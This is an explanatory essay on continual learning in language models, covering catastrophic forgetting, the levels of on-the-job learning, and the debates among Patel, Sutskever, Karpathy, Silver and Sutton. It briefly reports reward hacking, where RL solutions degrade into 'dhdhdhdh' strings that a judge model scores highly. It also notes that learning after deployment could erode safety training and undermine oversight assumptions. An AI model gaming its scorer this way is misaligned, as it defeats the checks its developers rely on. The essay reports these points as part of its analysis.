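# Forecasts that AI systems will learn on the job, and what would follow if they did

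## Why released AI models stop learning, and what learning on the job could mean

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. A developer trains the model on a vast amount of text and then on practice tasks, and it learns through changes to the numbers inside it. After release, these numbers stay fixed. A model that has drafted a law firm's letters for a year therefore has no more information about the firm than it had on the first day, apart from any notes someone has saved for it.

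Machine-learning researchers call the missing ability continual learning, which means learning new things one after another after the initial training without losing the old ones. Learning on the job is continual learning from the work a model does for its users. Since 2025 a number of researchers and commentators have argued that the lack of this ability is the main limit on AI systems, and some expect a large jump in ability once deployed models keep learning and their many copies pool what they learn. Others think that letting models keep notes and making them bigger will be enough. The dispute is partly about terminology, because people use "learning on the job" for at least four different things, some of which are already in products.

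### How a model is made

A language model is a neural network, which consists of many simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit's activity affects another's. The weights begin as random numbers. In pretraining, the developer runs text through the network, which predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one) by giving every possible token a probability. An algorithm then works out whether slightly raising or lowering each weight would have made the correct token more probable, and adjusts the weight a little in that direction. After many such adjustments, the weights encode grammar, a good deal of history and chemistry, and several programming languages, though nobody chose where in the network any of this would be stored.

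A pretrained network continues text, but it does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions, so the developer then puts it through post-training. The model usually learns to imitate good answers first. Reinforcement learning (RL) follows. The model makes an attempt, something scores it, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score can come from human preferences (RL from human feedback, or RLHF) or from a program that checks the result, such as the tests a piece of code must pass (RL with verifiable rewards, or RLVR). In their survey of the field, *Continual Learning in Transition*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that developers now run several of these stages in a row, then keep updating the model after release, and that each round can erode what the model learned in earlier ones.

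A model's weights do not change between versions. A user's thanks or complaint does not update them; at most, the developer adds the conversation to the training data for a later model. In explaining its own different approach, Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, said that most providers train on static datasets or use paid labellers, and release a new model every few months.

### Two places to put a new fact

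Suppose a dental practice uses a model to answer patients' e-mails, and in March the practice stops opening on Wednesdays.

The receptionist can type this into the session. The sentence is then part of the context, the text available to the model, and the model takes it into account in every reply. The correction works at once because the model's weights, which haven't changed, already equip it to use a sentence like that one. Researchers call this in-context learning. But when the session ends the text is gone, and the next morning the model offers somebody Wednesday at ten. The practice can fix that by saving the sentence in a file and having the software paste it into every new session. If there are many documents, the software can search for the relevant ones and paste in only those, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in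 an AI newsletter, compares a model that works this way to Leonard in the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and can only check his notes, such as the clues he tattoos on himself.

The lesson can instead be stored in the model's weights. Someone collects a few hundred correct replies and trains the model on them until it stops offering Wednesdays even without a reminder in its context. The training may also teach things that are hard to put in a file, such as which vaguely worded complaint deserves a same-day appointment. According to *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents*, a survey of October 2026, updating weights is attractive because the model can use the lesson without looking it up and may apply it to cases that the training examples did not include.

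Suppose the practice reopens on Wednesdays. If the closure is recorded in the file, the receptionist can delete that line. If the model learned it through a change to its weights, there is no line to delete, because the change is spread across numbers that also serve other purposes. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* draws the same contrast for harmful material: an operator can delete a bad document, but nobody yet knows how to reliably remove a bad pattern from the weights.

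### Catastrophic forgetting

Training on new material can also erase what a network learned earlier. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on the "ones" addition facts, 17 sums from 1+1 to 9+1 and 1+2 to 1+9, until it got all of them right. Then they trained it on the "twos". As French (1999) recounts in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, within one to five rounds of the new sums the score on the old ones fell from 100% to 20%. After five more rounds it was 1%, and by the fifteenth round the network got none of them right. In an older experiment, by contrast, volunteers who had learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives ("dax" with "regal") and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables forgot the first list only gradually.

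Let $L_1(\theta)$ be the network's error on the ones when its weights have the values $\theta$, and $L_2(\theta)$ its error on the twos. The experimenter wants weights that keep $L_1 + L_2$ low, but the second round of training computes only $L_2$. The algorithm therefore moves the weights in whatever direction lowers $L_2$, even if $L_1$ rises. That rise can be steep because the network uses the same weights for both digits, and small changes in some directions ruin the old answers. French describes such places as "weight cliffs". He also traces the problem to the shared weights that make networks useful, since they let a network generalise from one case to another but also let new learning overwrite the old.

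Values of $\theta$ that work for both the old and the new material often exist. McCloskey and Cohen found that interference was catastrophic when the network trained on the two in sequence, but not when it trained on them together. So the problem is worst for a learner that gets only the new material, in whatever order it comes, which is roughly the position of anyone learning on the job.

Popular accounts overstate how clearly this carries over to today's models. Transformer says that forgetting is as inevitable in large language models as it was in toy networks, and that a developer who wants to update a model has to retrain it on everything it had learned plus the new material. The second claim is too strong. In one experiment reviewed by Hou and colleagues, models of up to 10 billion weights learned new bodies of text with almost no loss on the old when the researchers mixed in a little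 of the original data and adjusted the learning rate. Another found that part of the measured forgetting in language models is shallow, meaning that the ability survives and a little retraining brings it back. But plain fine-tuning on new tasks still does damage. The same survey cites a team that found that knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension all declined as fine-tuning went on, and declined more in larger models within the range of 1 to 7 billion weights. Tests with a benchmark called TRACE showed that training on a sequence of new tasks also weakens a model's instruction-following and its safety training.

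Writers on this subject often contrast AI models with the brain. In *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995) observed that damage to the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, disrupts recent memories but leaves remote ones intact. They proposed that the hippocampus stores a new experience quickly, then reinstates the memory in the neocortex many times. Each repetition changes the connections there a little, so lasting knowledge builds up slowly. A language model has rough counterparts of both parts, with its context as the fast one and its weights as the slow one, but in a released model nothing transfers material from the context to the weights.

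The contrast is a useful picture but weak evidence. A later paper, *Evidence for complementary learning systems within the hippocampus*, complicates the two-part scheme by reporting that people also pick up general structure within minutes, and that the hippocampus seems to be involved. Some brains are also prone to this kind of forgetting. French cites rats that learned to expect food after 40 seconds, then after 8, and then took as long to relearn the 40-second interval as they had taken to learn the 8-second one, as though the second lesson had wiped out the first.

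### Other reasons to keep the weights fixed

Forgetting alone does not explain why companies freeze their models, because a developer who still has the old training data can mix some into every update. Freezing also protects a model from its users. Transformer notes that if a model changed with every piece of feedback, malicious people could easily make it racist, and well-meaning ones might erode its training by accident. Another reason is that frozen models are more predictable. Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at IBM, told the company's magazine that "modern AI relies on static weights to build trust": what worked yesterday should work today, whereas a model that kept learning might treat one customer differently from the next.

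A released model also accumulates benchmark reports, security reviews, integration tests and sometimes an outside sign-off. Each applies to one exact set of weights, so it no longer holds if the model keeps learning. *In-Cell Learning* (2026), a technical paper on ways around the problem, identifies the loss of this certification, rather than computing time, as the main constraint on letting a deployed model learn.

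### Four rungs

The things that people call learning on the job differ in what changes, and in how long the change lasts. They form a ladder.

1. The model improves within a session. It uses what is in its context and nothing survives the end. Anyone who corrects the tone of one letter in a chat with Claude and gets the next letter in the corrected tone has seen this.
2. The model, or the software around it, keeps notes between sessions. The weights stay frozen. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, gave frozen models an external memory that boils each task down to written rules, and success rates rose from trial to trial while the same models without the memory stayed flat (all three work at The Memory Company, so they have a stake in the result).
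3. The developer periodically retrains the model on data from its use and ships a new version. Cursor turns the reactions of people who use Composer, its coding model, into a training signal, and has described producing a new checkpoint, or saved version of the weights, every five hours.
4. The weights change as the work is done, and the change lasts. It may apply to one user's private copy or to everyone's.

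The fourth rung is still mostly at the research stage. The closest recent work is a method that Ali Behrouz and Vahab Mirrokni of Google Research presented on 27 October 2026. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google's Next Update Won't Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It*, the model alternates between two phases. In the "wake" phase, it holds new information in fast short-term components. In the scheduled "sleep" phase, it takes no input, moves that information into new long-term weights and rehearses on examples it generates for itself. When the researchers had it learn one unfamiliar language after another, it lost almost nothing of the earlier ones, whereas ordinary fine-tuning caused forgetting. Google has not announced a product that works this way.

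Retraining every five hours is close to rung 4 for all users, except that a developer still gathers the data centrally and has a distinct version to test before release. A change in the weights must also last to count as rung 4. Some methods, known as test-time training, adjust a few weights to suit each input and reset them before the next one, which for the user amounts to rung 1.

People in the field define continual learning differently, so the term alone doesn't show which rung a claim refers to. Transformer counts something as learning only if the weights change, which rules out rungs 1 and 2. Hou and colleagues argue for widening "continual learning" to include memory systems and libraries of saved skills outside the model. Products already on sale can do continual learning under the wide definition, but under the narrow one it has barely been used outside the laboratory. Dario Amodei,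 the head of Anthropic, said in August 2025 that continual learning may be "not as difficult as it seems", and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that it would get "solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. Neither remark, as Transformer quotes it, specifies which rung the speaker meant.

### Where the forecasters part

Three questions divide them once the rungs are clear.

Researchers and commentators disagree about whether rung 4 is needed. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" in June 2025, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, later agreed with him. The researcher Nathan Lambert holds that continued scaling will produce something indistinguishable from human learning without any special breakthrough. One small test gives Patel's view some support. In *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), researchers at UC Berkeley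 and elsewhere put a model of about 8 billion weights through three unrelated subjects in turn (using software tools, answering financial questions, and biology). A method that only rewrote the model's instructions gained almost 40% on finance, then lost nearly all of that gain after the biology stage. Only one of the eight methods finished at or above its starting level in all three subjects, and it changed the weights while pulling the model back towards its own earlier answers. But when the same team had a model work through chains of actions in software, a written playbook and retraining both beat the untouched model at every chain length. An 8-billion-weight model is also tiny compared with those of the leading laboratories, and larger models may make much better use of notes.

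People who agree that rung 4 is needed disagree about whether it can be done at useful scale. The survey *Memory for Large Language Models* (2026) lists lifelong memory without full retraining among the central open problems in building large models. Bing Liu, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Chicago who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that forgetting is only part of the difficulty, because current methods still depend on people to supply neatly packaged data. A system that learned as humans do, Liu said, would have to collect its own data and work out what problem it was solving.

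Transformer raises the possibility that a single continually learning model could learn every job in the digital world. *Are we in a continual learning overhang*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that human-level AI may come sooner than expected if the new techniques scale. It also says that some research on controlling such systems assumes their weights stay frozen.

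## The view that learning on the job is the main thing missing

Dwarkesh Patel came to this view by trying to use language models for his podcast's chores. Patel (2025) reports spending probably more than a hundred hours building small tools to turn automatic transcripts into readable prose, pick out clips worth posting, and draft essays with him passage by passage. These are short, text-only tasks, so they should suit language models better than almost anything else. He rated the models five out of ten and was bothered less by the score than by their lack of improvement. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things and thinking about what his audience liked. He had no way to give a model feedback it could learn from in that way, so he could only keep rewriting its instructions.

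### Lessons that vanish

The essays are the clearest example of the problem. A model's first few paragraphs were always bad. Patel would throw one out, write his own and show it to the model, and about four paragraphs in, its suggestions started to be good. The model could evidently pick up his taste within a session, but it didn't keep what it had learned, so the next essay began with bad paragraphs again.

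Software can retain some of what it learns in a session by summarising it and carrying the summary forward, as Anthropic's coding assistant Claude Code does. Patel found that these summaries left out important details. He and the assistant would work out an optimisation, the summary would omit the reason for it, and the assistant would later undo the change.

He compares the arrangement to teaching the saxophone by letting each student try once, make a mistake and leave. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student, who has never held a saxophone either, reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker. However good the notes become, nobody learns to play. The analogy works well for skills that people can't put into words, but badly for facts that are easy to write down, such as a dental practice's opening hours. It also treats the model as a beginner, when a released model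 is closer to an experienced session musician, who can do a lot with a page of notes on what a band likes.

Patel concluded from all this that if AI progress stopped that day, less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear, because models would handle many subtasks but could not build up the context that makes someone worth employing. He was answering Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, who had told him that even if progress stalled, companies could collect enough data on white-collar tasks to automate them within five years. Nobody can check the 25% figure, since progress did not stop. In *Dwarkesh Patel on continual learning*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, rejects the broader claim behind the forecast. He argues that people would reorganise work around what frozen models can do, and that this alone could transform the economy. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety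 researcher, made a more damaging point in a reply to Patel. He thought simple fine-tuning and a bit of RL would probably be enough for those particular podcast tasks, and that nobody had yet packaged this as an easy feature.

### Sutskever's fifteen-year-old

Ilya Sutskever, who now runs the research company Safe Superintelligence, reached a similar view by considering a different puzzle. In his November 2025 interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he asks how models can do so well on hard tests and yet behave so oddly in ordinary use. In his example, a user asks a model to fix a bug, and it introduces a second one. When the user points out the second bug, the model brings back the first.

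Sutskever's main explanation is that developers choose RL tasks with the published tests in mind, and that models apply too little of what they learn to other tasks. He imagines two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career. Sutskever thinks today's models are like the first student, but more extreme. He calls it "a very fundamental thing" that models generalise so much worse than people.

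Sutskever suggests that part of what people have is a good value function, which estimates along the way how things are going. In RL as companies mostly practise it, a model may take thousands of steps before it gets a score, and it learns nothing until then. A chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong, and a teenager learning to drive can tell how badly she is driving without an examiner. Emotions may be part of how people make these estimates. Sutskever recalls reading about a man whose brain damage took away his emotions. The man still spoke well and solved puzzles, but he needed hours to choose a pair of socks.

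He still sees value functions only as a way to go faster, since developers could do the same things more slowly without them. He says he has opinions about the deeper cause of human learning ability but cannot discuss them in public, so outsiders know what he thinks is missing but cannot judge how he would fix it.

Sutskever also proposes a different target from AGI (artificial general intelligence). He says the term caught on as a reaction to narrow systems such as chess programs, and that pretraining then seemed to deliver AGI because more of it made a model better at nearly everything at once. He thinks both ideas overshot. "A human being is not an AGI", he told Patel, because a person has a foundation of skills, lacks a huge amount of knowledge, and relies on continual learning for the rest. The superintelligence he has in mind is like a "superintelligent 15-year-old", an eager student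 who knows little and goes off to become a programmer or a doctor. Its release would start a period of trial and error. Sutskever agreed when Patel described this as a mind that can learn every job in the economy, rather than a finished mind that already knows how to do them all.

If superintelligence is redefined as being a superb learner, then learning is necessary by definition. A model trained in advance for every common job would not qualify, even though it would do most of the work people do. The redefinition therefore doesn't settle the real disagreement, which is over whether anyone can train such a model.

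### Paying for practice in advance

Patel took that up a month later in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. By then a supply chain of companies was building RL environments, which are practice settings where a model learns tasks such as navigating a web browser or writing financial models in Excel. Patel argues that spending on these environments doesn't fit the belief that human-like AI is close. Either models will soon learn on the job by themselves, which would make the practice pointless, or they won't, and then AGI is not imminent. His reasoning is that a human-like AI wouldn't need this practice, since people don't rehearse every piece of software they might one day use.

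Patel answers two replies. The first is that the environments are meant for building an automated AI researcher, which will then solve learning. Patel finds it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that people have failed to solve for most of a century, and he notes that an AI researcher wouldn't need to be taught to make a consultant's slides. The second is that teaching a skill once, centrally, is more efficient than teaching it again for each customer. He grants this for common tools such as browsers, but says most jobs depend on skills specific to one company or team.

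Patel's example comes from a dinner with an AI researcher and a biologist. The biologist had been looking at slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or only looked like one. The researcher said that image classification was a textbook problem and that they could easily train for it. Patel thinks this misses why human labour is valuable. The lab would need one training pipeline for its own way of preparing slides and another for next week's small task, and neither would be worth building, whereas a person can simply be told what to do.

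The same essay dismisses the common explanation that firms adopt any new technology slowly. Companies hire strangers all the time, and a model that worked like a person would be easier to take on because it could read all the firm's files in minutes.

The dilemma leaves out two possibilities, though. A reader's reply beneath *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* suggests that training in enough varied environments might teach models to act in the world, much as pretraining taught them common sense, and produce agents that adapt to unfamiliar situations and keep notes as they work. Such training would then be a way to build models that learn on the job. Also, a company that expected such models in three years would still have reason to sell models trained to use Excel in the meantime.

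### Skills that nobody can practise a thousand times

By June 2026 Patel had a more exact account of what training in advance can and can't teach. He begins by asking why computer use, meaning the operation of ordinary websites and programs through the screen, has improved so much more slowly than coding. RL with verifiable rewards ought to work for computer use, because it is easy to check whether the right item was ordered or the tax form was submitted.

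Some of the reasons are mundane. Models see much less good visual material than text in pretraining, and an hour of video takes up about a million tokens of context. But Patel, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, adds that a skill must be "grindable" as well as verifiable, a condition he thinks people underrate. A skill is grindable if a developer can run many attempts at it in parallel, using a simulator that behaves the same way each time and can be reset. Coding is grindable because the developer can remove a feature from a piece of software, give a thousand copies of the model identical versions of it, and let them all try to put the feature back. A thousand copies can't practise the same checkout on Amazon, because Amazon would detect the bots and block them.

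Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, had made a similar point some months earlier. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), he lists what a practice environment needs: it must be possible to start a new attempt at any time, it must be practical to make many attempts, and some automatic process must score them. The first two together are roughly what Patel calls grindability. Patel also asks which parts of working life fail the test.

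Computer use is hard to train only for now, since developers can build copies of Gmail or Slack for models to practise on. Building them takes a lot of labour, but Patel expects models to become good enough at coding to do it themselves. Other skills look much harder to train. An AI that learns to build a business, win court cases or get a candidate elected has to act in the real world, and the result may take months or years to arrive. Nobody can rerun an election campaign a thousand times with small changes to find out which decision won it. Patel asks what the environment would be for making a model as good at politics as Lyndon Johnson. RL researchers call such settings "reset-free" and "non-stationary" and regard them as an open problem.

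RLVR might still produce a good politician. The companies are betting that enough practice on grindable tasks will create a general ability to plan, recover from errors and learn within a session, which the model could then use in a Senate race. Patel calls this "an open empirical question", and his evidence against the bet is weak. Dario Amodei had told him that models may do worse at long context because developers train them at shorter lengths, and Patel wonders whether training on short tasks also fails to carry over to long ones. He admits he may be reading too much into the remark.

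The argument is stronger on the value of deployment. If some skills appear only in real work, the data for training them has to come from there, and Patel estimates that companies spend 30–50% of their computing power on serving users without learning from it. He compares the model to a brilliant graduate student who has done endless case studies but has never been allowed an internship. "Thrown away" slightly overstates the loss, because developers do use some conversations to train later models and Cursor retrains on its users' reactions. They mostly lose the details that matter only in one workplace.

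### A million times more data

Grindability matters because models need so many attempts. Patel tries to quantify this in *The data black hole at the center of AI*. A person hears and reads around 2,000 words an hour, which comes to about 200 million tokens over eighteen years of waking life. Frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, which he calls close to a million-fold difference. By his figures, 10 trillion tokens would be 50,000 times the human total, and a million-fold difference would require 200 trillion.

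Would bigger networks close the gap? The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, and Patel puts the largest models at about 5 trillion weights. He answers with the scaling law from DeepMind's Chinchilla paper of 2022, which predicts a model's error $L$ from its number of weights $N$ and its training tokens $D$:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$E$ is an error that no amount of training removes, and the fitted exponents are about $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$. Computing cost grows with $N \times D$. For a given budget, the error is lowest when $\alpha A/N^{\alpha} = \beta B/D^{\beta}$, so the size term, $A/N^{\alpha}$, is then $0.28/0.34$, or 0.82, times the data term, $B/D^{\beta}$. If $N$ grows without limit, the size term vanishes, and the data term can rise to 1.82 times its old value without raising the total error. Because the data term varies as $D^{-0.28}$,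 the model then needs $1.82^{1/0.28}$, or about 8.5, times less data. Patel rounds this to ten, which is very little compared with a gap of 50,000 or more.

The calculation rules out size as a complete answer for networks of this kind trained in this way. But it concerns a network that learns to predict text from nothing, and someone starting a new job has already learned a great deal. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a 2026 LessWrong essay, makes this its main objection, describing a teenager who learns to drive in thirty hours as "fine-tuned on driving after a roughly two decade-long pretraining run". The essay cites a 2018 experiment by Dubey and colleagues, who took a simple platform game and disguised the things players normally recognise, such as ladders, keys and monsters. Players finished the original in under two minutes but needed more than twenty for the disguised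 version, in which they moved almost at random.

It is unclear how much of the human advantage comes from such prior knowledge and how much from a better way of learning. Patel argues that because the genome holds about 3 gigabytes and a frontier model takes up terabytes, people can't have inherited anything like a trained network, though evolution may have given them good learning rules. Sutskever notes that evolution had hundreds of millions of years to prepare animals for seeing and moving, so human skill at these might rest on an inherited head start. But mathematics and coding are far too recent for that, and people still learn them reliably, which suggests to him that people "might have just better machine learning, period".

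The Dubey experiment weakens that inference. Video games are recent too, and people learn them quickly by using what they already know about gravity and falling. People may learn mathematics in the same way, by drawing on older abilities with space, quantity and language. A weaker form of Sutskever's point still holds, since people apply whatever they draw on to very different tasks.

*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* disputes that people learn from less data than AI models. It counts everything a child sees, hears and touches, and concludes that the total plausibly matches a frontier model's training data. Patel's estimate, which also includes the senses, is far lower, at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, and the difference shows how imprecise any conversion of eyesight into tokens is. Patel and Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who replied to the essay, make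 the stronger point that people born blind or deaf are just as intelligent as everyone else, so the volume of sensory data can't be what makes people clever. Byrnes adds that no existing algorithm could spend the equivalent of eighteen years in virtual worlds and then learn to drive in thirty hours, so the comparison still favours the brain when the AI has had comparable experience.

For learning on the job, the childhood totals matter less than how much training the next skill takes. Patel says each new skill takes hundreds of experts writing examples and marking schemes, and in RL a model makes hundreds or thousands of attempts at a problem that a student would try once or twice. A trained programmer does not need a hundred professors to learn another programming language. He cites job advertisements as evidence but gives no measurements. Companies may also buy so many examples because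 they want models to be as reliable as an expert for every customer.

### Three complaints that people run together

Suppose the receptionist at the dental practice marks which patients' complaints deserved a same-day appointment. If the model learns to recognise these complaints by Friday but has lost the lesson by Monday, it lacks memory between sessions. If the developer does train the lesson into the weights, but the training takes ten thousand marked complaints and the practice gets a hundred a month, the problem is low sample efficiency. If the training succeeds, but the practice then begins to treat children and the model misses urgent cases because parents describe pain differently, the problem is weak generalisation.

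Better notes would help a model that forgets between sessions, but not one that needs ten thousand examples to learn something. A model could also learn from a single example and still forget the lesson by the next day. Patel's first essay was mostly about memory. In his June 2026 essays he ties memory to sample efficiency, arguing that a single job supplies little data, so a model that is to store its lessons in its weights must be able to learn from little. He cites Cursor's Tab model, which predicts a programmer's next edit and keeps learning after release. This works because the model learns the same thing, which suggestions people accept, from more than 400 million requests a day. Patel knows of no model that learns different things for different users in this way.

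Sutskever treats generalisation as the more basic problem. That makes some sense, because a learner who draws a wider lesson from each example needs fewer examples. But better generalisation alone wouldn't let a model remember what it did last week.

### What else may be missing

In Patel's October 2025 interview with him, *AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy treats the lack of continual learning as only one of four reasons why nobody would yet employ a model as they would an intern. He says that models don't remember what someone tells them, and also that they aren't intelligent enough, handle images and other media poorly, and can't use a computer properly.

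He agrees with Patel on that item, and he compares the missing step, moving what is in a model's context into its weights, to sleep. Models also don't reflect. Someone who reads a book argues with it and fits it to what they already know, whereas a model in training just predicts the next word.

He also thinks that RL is "terrible", though better than what came before. If a model makes a hundred attempts at a mathematics problem and three reach the right answer, the algorithm reinforces every step in those three, including the wrong turns. Scoring each step would be better, and developers have tried using a second model as the judge. In one case the scores suddenly became perfect because the solutions, which started sensibly, trailed off into "dhdhdhdh", a string that the judge scored highly. Sutskever's value functions could have the same problem, because the most obvious way to build one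 is to train a model to judge progress.

In his June 2025 reply to Patel, Greenblatt doubted that learning was the main obstacle. He wrote that AI systems could not match a person with three hours to spend on software engineering, usually because they acted clumsily or got confused. He thought they also judged their own work too unreliably and needed too many examples to learn, but he regarded both problems as matters of degree that were already improving.

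Other critics consider data efficiency the bigger problem. Yarrow Bouchard, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, sees this gap between people and models as a sign that AGI isn't near, because nobody knows how to close it. On this view, continual learning alone would help little, because a model that kept updating its weights but needed thousands of examples for each lesson would learn too slowly to keep up with changes in most jobs. Patel's later position largely incorporates this objection, since he now treats continual learning and data efficiency as one problem.

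### What the models of 2026 have changed

The claim that has held up worst is that users are stuck with whatever abilities a model has out of the box. By June 2026 Patel himself thought it was obvious to anyone who used AI for coding that models were solving harder problems over longer periods, and his picture of the near future starts with a model that works alongside someone for a full week. Greenblatt's three-hour limit applied to an earlier period. Models improved this much even though their weights stayed fixed after release, so much of what looked like a need for learning on the job was a need for better work within a session. The original complaint, that models don't keep what they learn, still applies when that week ends.

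Evidence on generalisation is mixed. In March 2026 the computer scientist Donald Knuth reported, in a note quoted by Willison (2026), that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved an open problem he had been working on for several weeks. That is hard to reconcile with the view that the model only combines solutions it has practised. But this is a single problem in mathematics, where Patel's theory predicts success because it is easy to practise and to check answers.

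Computer use fits his theory too, so far. In 2025 he bet against Anthropic researchers who expected reliable agents by the end of 2026, partly because a model might have to work for two hours before anyone could score the attempt. A year later he still described progress as slow. He expects copied websites to fix the problem now. If they do, it will be because they let models practise the skill over and over, which wouldn't show how a model would do in a courtroom. If a model trained only on things people can simulate became good at something nobody can simulate, that would be strong evidence against his theory.

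Patel has conceded the most on economics. In December 2025 he wrote that developers could not automate even one job by training models in a fixed set of skills. Six months later he accepted that AI companies' revenue is evidence that such training is enormously valuable, since a company pays for it once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. He still thinks that many jobs, including software engineering, involve daily problems that are very different from anything in the training data. He would bet that demand for human engineers will be higher in 2028 than it was when he wrote.

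## The view that agents should learn from a lifelong stream of experience

Some researchers want to build an agent that acts, sees what happens and learns from it for as long as it runs. They regard fluent language as only one part of what such an agent needs, and they think Patel starts in the wrong place when he asks what he would have to add to a language model before he could employ it like a person.

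The best-known statement of this view is *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, an April 2025 paper by David Silver and Richard Sutton. They predicted that agents' own experience would replace human writing as the main source of progress and would eventually far exceed it in scale. Silver worked on the Go-playing programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero. Sutton, his former teacher, shared the 2024 Turing Award for helping to found modern reinforcement learning.

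### Why human data might run out

Silver and Sutton accept that a model can become competent at a wide range of tasks by imitating people. They doubt that imitation can take it much further in mathematics, coding and science, because developers have already used, or soon will use, most of the data good enough to improve a strong model. More human data wouldn't contain the theorems and treatments that people have yet to discover. A fixed procedure for making artificial data wouldn't help for long, because an improving model soon becomes too strong to learn much from it.

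The data therefore has to improve as the learner does, which happens when the data comes from the learner's own attempts. Their example is AlphaProof, a theorem-proving program from Google DeepMind. It started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more by trial and error, using a proof checker to determine which attempts worked. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

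### One assistant, four changes

Silver and Sutton think agents must change in four ways, and their example of a health assistant shows what each change would involve. The assistant connects to its user's wearable devices, and the user has asked it to improve his fitness.

On this view, an AI assistant would learn from one long stream of experience. When a user asks a chatbot today why he is tired, little or nothing from the answer carries over to his next question. The assistant would instead follow his sleep, activity and diet for many months and aim for results over that whole period. It might recommend training that leaves him sore for two weeks because he would be fitter by spring.

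The assistant also observes and acts in the world. It reads its user's heart rate directly instead of relying on his account of how he feels. Silver and Sutton expect agents to operate computers both through the screens people use and by running code, so the assistant could book the gym session itself.

The third change concerns rewards. At present an expert typically reads a model's health advice and scores it before anyone has followed it. Silver and Sutton call this prejudgement, and they object that a model trained this way can't discover better advice than the expert can recognise. They want "grounded" rewards, which measure consequences. For fitness, these could combine resting heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. A person's opinion can also be grounded if it comes after the event, such as when someone who has eaten a cake reports whether it was good.

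Somebody still has to choose the signals and their relative importance. Silver and Sutton suggest that a second neural network could do this. If $x_t$ is everything the assistant observes at time $t$, from both the user and his devices, the network turns it into a reward $r_\phi(x_t)$, where $\phi$ stands for the network's weights. The assistant then tries to maximise

$$\sum_t \gamma^t \, r_\phi(x_t)$$

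where $\gamma$, a number slightly below 1, makes distant rewards count a little less. Meanwhile the user says from time to time how satisfied he is, and an outer training process adjusts $\phi$ to raise his satisfaction. A few human judgements could thus steer a great deal of automatic learning. Silver and Sutton add that people could use this process to correct a bad reward before it did much harm, which the safety researcher Steven Byrnes disputes.

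Finally, the assistant plans by predicting consequences. To choose between suggesting a local gym and a health podcast, it uses a learned model of the world to estimate how each would affect his heart rate and sleep, and what he would say about it. When a prediction turns out wrong, it corrects the model. Silver and Sutton see no reason for the assistant to reason the way people do when it plans. They point out that a system trained on human reasoning 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events as the work of spirits, and that people got past such ideas only by testing them against the world.

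In a footnote, Silver and Sutton count any adaptation to experience as learning, including adaptation within a model's context, which makes their proposal broader than it looks. A language model with frozen weights and a year of heart-rate data in its context would meet part of their description, although they clearly hope for more.

### A world bigger than any model

Sutton has since become more sceptical of current methods. In their 2025 paper, he and Silver wrote that existing technology, with well-chosen algorithms, was already a strong enough foundation. By July 2026 he was calling deep learning "weak and inefficient" and asking for fundamentally new ideas, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*. That month he and his former student Khurram Javed left Keen Technologies, John Carmack's AI company, to found Oak Lab in Toronto. Its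 agents would learn from experience instead of large datasets, according to BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*.

The reasoning behind Oak Lab rests on the big world hypothesis, which Sutton and Javed explain in Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. (The hosts work for a venture capital firm, and Sutton mentions having talked to them about investing.) They argue that the world is much more complex than any agent in it, partly because it contains other agents, and two equally large minds can't fully model each other. Every agent must therefore rely on rough approximations, and one that works well in the part of the world it is in now will work badly in the part it enters next, so no amount of training in advance can be enough. In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World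 Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) develop the idea by treating the agent as a computation inside the world it has to deal with.

Sutton concludes that artificial training data is "a big mistake", because the program that generates it is tiny compared with the world. One of the hosts, Sonya Huang, objected that newer self-driving car companies train mostly in simulation, and that this works. Javed asked how many engineers had to build the simulator, compare it with real roads and repair it. He would like the agent to do all that itself, by learning its own simulator and correcting it whenever a prediction fails. As an example of a skill nobody can prepare in advance, he described a drone that steers by echoes, like a bat. A company would first need experts to work out what the training data should be.

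Huang's objection still has force. Under the hypothesis, a fixed model will always be imperfect, but this is equally true of a model a trillion times larger than today's, so the hypothesis can't be used to predict how imperfect a given model will be at a given job. Retraining every few months may be enough for a model that drafts contracts but far too infrequent for one that predicts a single customer's moods. A frozen model can also adapt to its surroundings through its context. Javed agrees that context can hold some of what an agent learns, but argues that the weights must also be able to change. He cites people who lose their sense of where their limbs are and can no longer walk. Over two or three years they learn to walk again by watching their feet, which means replacing a skill they had relied on for decades.

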